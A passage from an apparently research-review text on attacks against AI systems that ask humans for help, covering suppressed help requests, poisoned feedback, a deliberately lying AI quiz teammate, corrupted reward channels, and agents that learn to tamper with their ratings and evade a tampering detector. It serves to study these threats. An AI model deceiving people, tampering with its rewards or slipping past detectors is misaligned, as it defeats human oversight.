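The defence extends SARD's penalty to the whole network. It reduced normal accuracy much less on the skin images, by 1.6 points, and preserved most of the remaining accuracy under attack.

These figures don't show how often the attacks changed who made the decision. On CIFAR-10, ten of the 13 possible targets were labels, so about three quarters of the targeted attacks would have been ordinary attempts to make a classifier give a wrong label. To measure the threat to human oversight, a researcher would also need to report how many necessary requests to a human the attacks prevented and how many needless ones they caused.

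There is little research on this subject. In the May 2026 version of the one-stage paper, Montreuil and colleagues wrote that they knew of only one earlier study of robustness in learning to defer, their own two-stage paper. Both papers study attacks on rejectors that have finished learning, and treat each case separately.

### What the expert gets to see

Most systems that learn to defer treat the information each expert receives as fixed. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) developed a system that also chooses what information to send. For each case, it picks an expert and at most one extra source of information, such as search results or records of the device used for a payment. It weighs the expected errors against the fees for the expert and the source, and must choose before seeing what the source contains.

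Their experiments measured cost and accuracy without an attacker, but an attacker might interfere less visibly by changing what information the system sends to the human. Suppose a fraud analyst is wrong 30% of the time when working from the payment details alone and 10% of the time when also given the device records, which cost the equivalent of 5 percentage points of error. The system should send the records. If an attacker alters the payment details so that the records look unhelpful, the system withholds them and the analyst is wrong three times as often, even though the system still asks the right person at the right time. Monitoring only the number of requests and who receives them would not reveal the attack.

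Similarly, people who approve an agent's actions can be deceived if they have only the agent's description to go on. They rely less on that description if they can look at the original case or fetch more information independently.

### Requests over time

A deployed system may keep learning which experts to ask. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm for cases that arrive in a stream while the set of available experts changes. Like a bandit algorithm, it learns only from the result of the choice it made. They prove that its regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3) in general, and no faster than √T when there is little noise.

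An attacker could poison the rewards of such a system by falsifying the feedback on a good expert's answers. This could teach the system to avoid that expert, just as false ratings taught the recommender to avoid film A. The system would then rarely consult the expert, so it would gather little evidence to correct the mistake. This is an inference from the bandit results, and no one appears to have published a test of it on a system that learns to defer.

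Published studies also do not seem to have measured attacks on an agent's decision to ask for help partway through a long task. The studies of separate cases could understate that threat, because a person may be willing to answer only a few questions during a task, so each request leaves fewer for later.

Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions and may ask a human for help with five of them. Only the 80th decision is dangerous, and the agent would normally ask about it. An attacker can falsify five earlier observations so that harmless decisions look doubtful. The agent uses its five requests on them and has to make the 80th decision without help. Every observation at that step is genuine, so an investigator who examined only the failure would find no tampering.

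McMahan and colleagues' construction could describe this attack if its actions included asking for help and its state included the number of remaining requests. A defender could use the same model to decide when the agent should use a request. The agent might, for example, require more doubt before each successive request, or save one request for actions that it can't undo. But an attacker who knew that the agent required more doubt each time could suppress a late request with a smaller change to the agent's observations, because the agent would already be reluctant to ask.

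## Advisers who give harmful answers

An agent that asks the right person at the right moment can still be harmed by a false answer. In the closest experiment, the roles are reversed and an AI advises people. Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, gave teams of students a malicious AI teammate and measured how much it hurt their scores.

### A lying adviser in a quiz team

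Each team had three university students and an AI assistant, and played 25 rounds of trivia. A round went as follows.

1. The students chose a difficulty level, and each answered the question alone.
2. They saw the AI's answer and discussed all four answers.
3. Each student divided a fixed number of points among the four team members, including themselves.
4. They learned the right answer, and the team scored the points that the students had given to whoever was right.

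To do well, the students had to work out how reliable each team member was.

For the first ten rounds, the AI was honest and 75% accurate. In each of the last 15, it decided whether to lie. It lied by copying the answer of the student with the best record so far, if that answer was wrong. Each lie reduced the students' trust in the AI, so it needed to predict how they would react, and Musaffar and colleagues tried two ways of doing this.

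The cognitive model comes from psychology. It treats trust as a random quantity with the average

(1 + w_s · n_s) / (2 + w_s · n_s + w_f · n_f),

where n_s and n_f are the numbers of right and wrong answers so far, and w_s and w_f measure how strongly a person reacts to each. If both weights are 1, an adviser with seven right answers and three wrong ones has an average trust of 8/12, or 0.67. One more wrong answer lowers this to 0.62, and one more right answer raises it to 0.69. The model then scales the values so that each student's trust in the four members adds up to 1.

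The data-driven model is a small neural network trained on earlier games. It uses the round number, who is right in the current round and everyone's record over the last five rounds to predict how the students will divide their points. With either model, the attacker searches possible sequences of truths and lies for the most damaging one.

The attack guided by the neural network clearly lowered scores in the 13 teams that faced it (p < 0.01). Scores also fell in the 12 teams that faced the cognitive model's attack, but a drop at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the attack did nothing (p = 0.12). According to the abstract, both attacks can effectively harm a team, which is more than the second result supports.

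Under the data-driven attack, the students gave steadily fewer points to the AI's answers, but they did not learn to favour their best teammate. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the AI may have damaged that teammate's standing by agreeing with them whenever it lied. The students may also have been too similar in ability to tell apart.

Part of the drop may come from losing a good adviser rather than from the lies. The paper's breakdown by difficulty implies that the students were right about 42% of the time in the first ten rounds. A team that split its points equally would then score 50% of the maximum with the honest AI ((3 × 0.42 + 0.75) / 4) and 42% with no AI. Rounds without an AI would have separated the two effects, as the no-feedback condition did in the tests of false tool results.

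### Language models judging the same advice

Musaffar and colleagues tested one language model at a time, although the paper's title mentions "teams of LLMs". They replayed the recorded games and had each model divide 100 points among the three students and the AI. They gave the model the four answers, the students' chat and everyone's record. They withheld the question because the model might have been able to answer it.

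DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly better than the students over the 25 rounds, while GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 scored slightly worse. All four did significantly worse in the attacked rounds, even though the prompt warned them that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose. Scores fell most for the two models that reason step by step, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, partly because they had scored best in the honest rounds.

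The attacker planned its lies around human trust, so one that planned them around a language model's trust might do more damage. But newer models might resist better than these four, which all date from early 2025 or before.

### When people advise the agent

A dishonest human adviser could use much the same method on an agent, building up a good record and then using the agent's trust to deceive it. In the quiz, every round counted equally. Where the stakes vary, an adviser who answers 99 minor questions truthfully and lies about the one that matters still has a 99% record. An agent could keep a separate record for important questions, but it would have few cases to judge by.

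The students also learned the right answer after every round, whereas an agent that asks how to repair a machine may not find out for months whether the advice was good. That gives a dishonest adviser more time to mislead it. The agent can defend itself by logging every answer and checking for patterns. But if its rule for weighing advice is fixed software, an attacker with a copy can practise deceiving it.

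*Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert* (Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees the outcomes of an expert's choices but not the choices themselves. If the learner assumes that the expert always makes the best choice, a dishonest expert can make the learner "confidently wrong".

Suppose the learner considers two possible worlds. In the true one, option A pays out 80% of the time and option B 20%. In the false one, A pays out 20% of the time and B 40%. The learner expects an expert to succeed 80% of the time in the first world and 40% in the second. By Bayes' rule, a long-run success rate below about 61% is evidence for the false world. The expert can lower the rate to 60% by secretly choosing B a third of the time. More data then makes the learner more certain that B is best.

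Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the learner estimate both the expert's behaviour and the state of the world, and compare how much it expects to learn from the expert with how much it expects to learn from its own experience. They assume that the expert cannot invent outcomes and does not change its behaviour over time. The AI in the quiz did change its behaviour, after round ten, so the second assumption does not hold there.

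### Honest advice that teaches the wrong lesson

An adviser can do harm without being malicious. Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a simplified version of the Atari game Kangaroo, in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. They gave the agent a sensible rule in advance, to go up whenever it was on a ladder, and built the rule in by raising the estimated value of going up in those situations.

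The agent learned to climb down so that it could climb up again, because the inflated value of being on a ladder exceeded the value of finishing the game. The reward shaping in Nodari's experiments avoids this problem because an agent that leaves a stage loses what it gained by reaching it.

The measured harm was small. GPT-5 wrote a set of good rules, and Golivand and colleagues counted how many each trained agent followed. The agent followed all three rules without advice and with the ladder rule alone, and two with the ladder rule and reward shaping combined. In a harder version with an enemy monkey, the agent followed one of four rules with or without the advance advice. It followed three when it could instead ask for advice up to three times, in the situations where it was least certain, and all four when the adviser also explained which features of the situation mattered.

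Checking whether the advice was true would not have prevented the loop, because going up is the right move on a ladder. An attacker who knew how an agent stores advice could look for true statements that the agent would misuse.

### Why an agent needs more than one source

Some false advice is impossible to detect by reasoning alone. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) show this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using the corrupt-reward Markov decision process (MDP). This model adds to an ordinary MDP a corruption function that turns the true reward r in state s into an observed reward C_s(r). The observed reward can come from a sensor, a program or a person's verdict. In one example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward, so the robot stays there.

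Their "no free lunch" theorem applies when any true rewards between 0 and 1 and any corruption are possible. Each world then has a mirror world, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes exactly the same things in both. Suppose the best policy in the first world earns 90 over 100 steps and the worst earns 10. A policy that earns G in the first world earns 100 − G in the mirror world, where the best policy also earns 90.

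- Its regret in the first world is 90 − G.
- Its regret in the mirror world is 90 − (100 − G) = G − 10.

These add up to 80, so the regret is at least 40 in one of the two worlds. In general, no policy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret.

Knowing that corruption is rare may not protect an agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that even an agent that tries to infer the true rewards can do almost as badly as possible when only two states are corrupt and most states offer a good reward. If an agent can learn about a state's reward only by visiting that state, it has no other source to check the reward against.

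The solution is to let the agent learn about a state from other sources, such as a supervisor's evaluation or a story. If at most q sources are corrupt, more than 2q sources are always enough, because the uncorrupted ones form a majority. With at most two corrupt sources, five are enough, but three can suffice if they all agree, because at least one of them must be uncorrupted.

### Three advisers on one channel

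The majority argument assumes that honest sources are never wrong, but people make mistakes. Suppose an agent puts a yes-or-no question to three independent advisers, each wrong 10% of the time, and follows the majority. The majority is wrong if exactly two advisers are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

This lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. The next table shows what happens if some advisers are dishonest and always give the wrong answer.

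| Advisers | None dishonest | One dishonest | Two dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | |
| 3 | 2.8% | 19% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.2% | 27% |

If one of three advisers is dishonest, the agent is wrong 19% of the time, so it would do better to ask a single honest person. Asking five advisers, one of them dishonest, would still be better than asking one honest person.

An attacker may not need to corrupt any of the advisers. If all three answers reach the agent through the same inbox, someone who controls the inbox can change them all and make the majority wrong every time. Changing the answers to 7.4% of questions is enough to bring the error rate back to 10%, which cancels the benefit of asking three people. Adding advisers on the same channel doesn't protect those questions, but using separate channels does, unless the advisers all rely on the same doctored report.

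The agent could instead act only when all three advisers agree, which makes sense only if waiting is safe. Three honest advisers agree on the right answer 73% of the time and on the wrong one 0.1% of the time. But if one adviser is dishonest, it can block the agent on 99% of questions, and on the other 1% all three give the wrong answer.

### Asking about a different action

The agent itself may also corrupt the advice it receives, if it learns that doing so leads to better ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a training method that removes this incentive under certain conditions. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other, then learns only from that rating.

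Suppose the agent can either work or tamper, and currently does each half the time. The supervisor rates working 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, working gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so it learns to tamper. If it instead asks about an action drawn independently of the one it took, half of all ratings get the extra 10, whichever action the question concerns. The average rating is then 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for tampering. This difference of 1 matches the supervisor's actual ratings, so the agent learns to work.

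Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The world stores each rating as the distance between two blocks that the agents can push. The table shows how often the agents tampered and how much true reward they earned.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards and a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
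| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the agent can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of learning their values. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental, and the best decoupled agent matched it.

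Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. The supervisor's rating takes long-term consequences into account, so the agent only has to maximise the next rating and has no reason to plan ahead for a chance to tamper. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

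The supervisor in these tests was a program that gave accurate ratings. A person might find it harder to judge an action that the agent didn't take. The proof also assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to a rating whichever action the question concerns. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings.

A dishonest adviser would not satisfy this condition, because an adviser reads the question and can choose when to lie. In the example, an adviser who adds 10 only when asked about tampering gives tampering an average rating of 10, compared with 1 for working. Decoupling does not change this, because the lie depends on the question rather than on what the agent has just done.

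### Guarantees for agents with a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid disasters by asking a mentor, and can ask less and less often. The agent never sees its rewards and learns only by asking what the mentor would do. They also prove that, without further assumptions, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. There may be too many kinds of situation to ask about, and the agent has to guess in those it has not asked about.

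The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent works out which action it would take, then looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If it finds one, it goes ahead; otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor says. It also occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions. As the task gets longer, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls to zero, as does the share of steps on which it asks.

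*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to MDPs in which some mistakes are permanent. The number of questions the agent asks over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the agent would ask about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n = 1 and about 530,000 if n = 10. The researchers say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

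Both results assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and reports it truthfully, but the mentor can be mediocre. They guarantee only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If an attacker answers every question according to a fixed harmful policy that meets the technical conditions, the theorem still applies, and the agent's performance approaches that of the harmful policy. The agent also asks less often as it learns, so an honest mentor who took over later would have fewer chances to correct it. If an attacker lies only occasionally, the proof may no longer hold, because it assumes that a single policy in the known class explains all the answers. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to build the system.

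With several mentors, the agent can aim to match the best of them. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a mentor when its own prospects look poor. The paper proves that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, on all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps. For a million steps, the exceptions would number about 10,000, or 1%. One harmful mentor therefore doesn't lower the standard that the agent eventually reaches. But the agent has to follow mentors for long stretches to find out how good they are, and a harmful mentor would control the agent's actions during its stretches.
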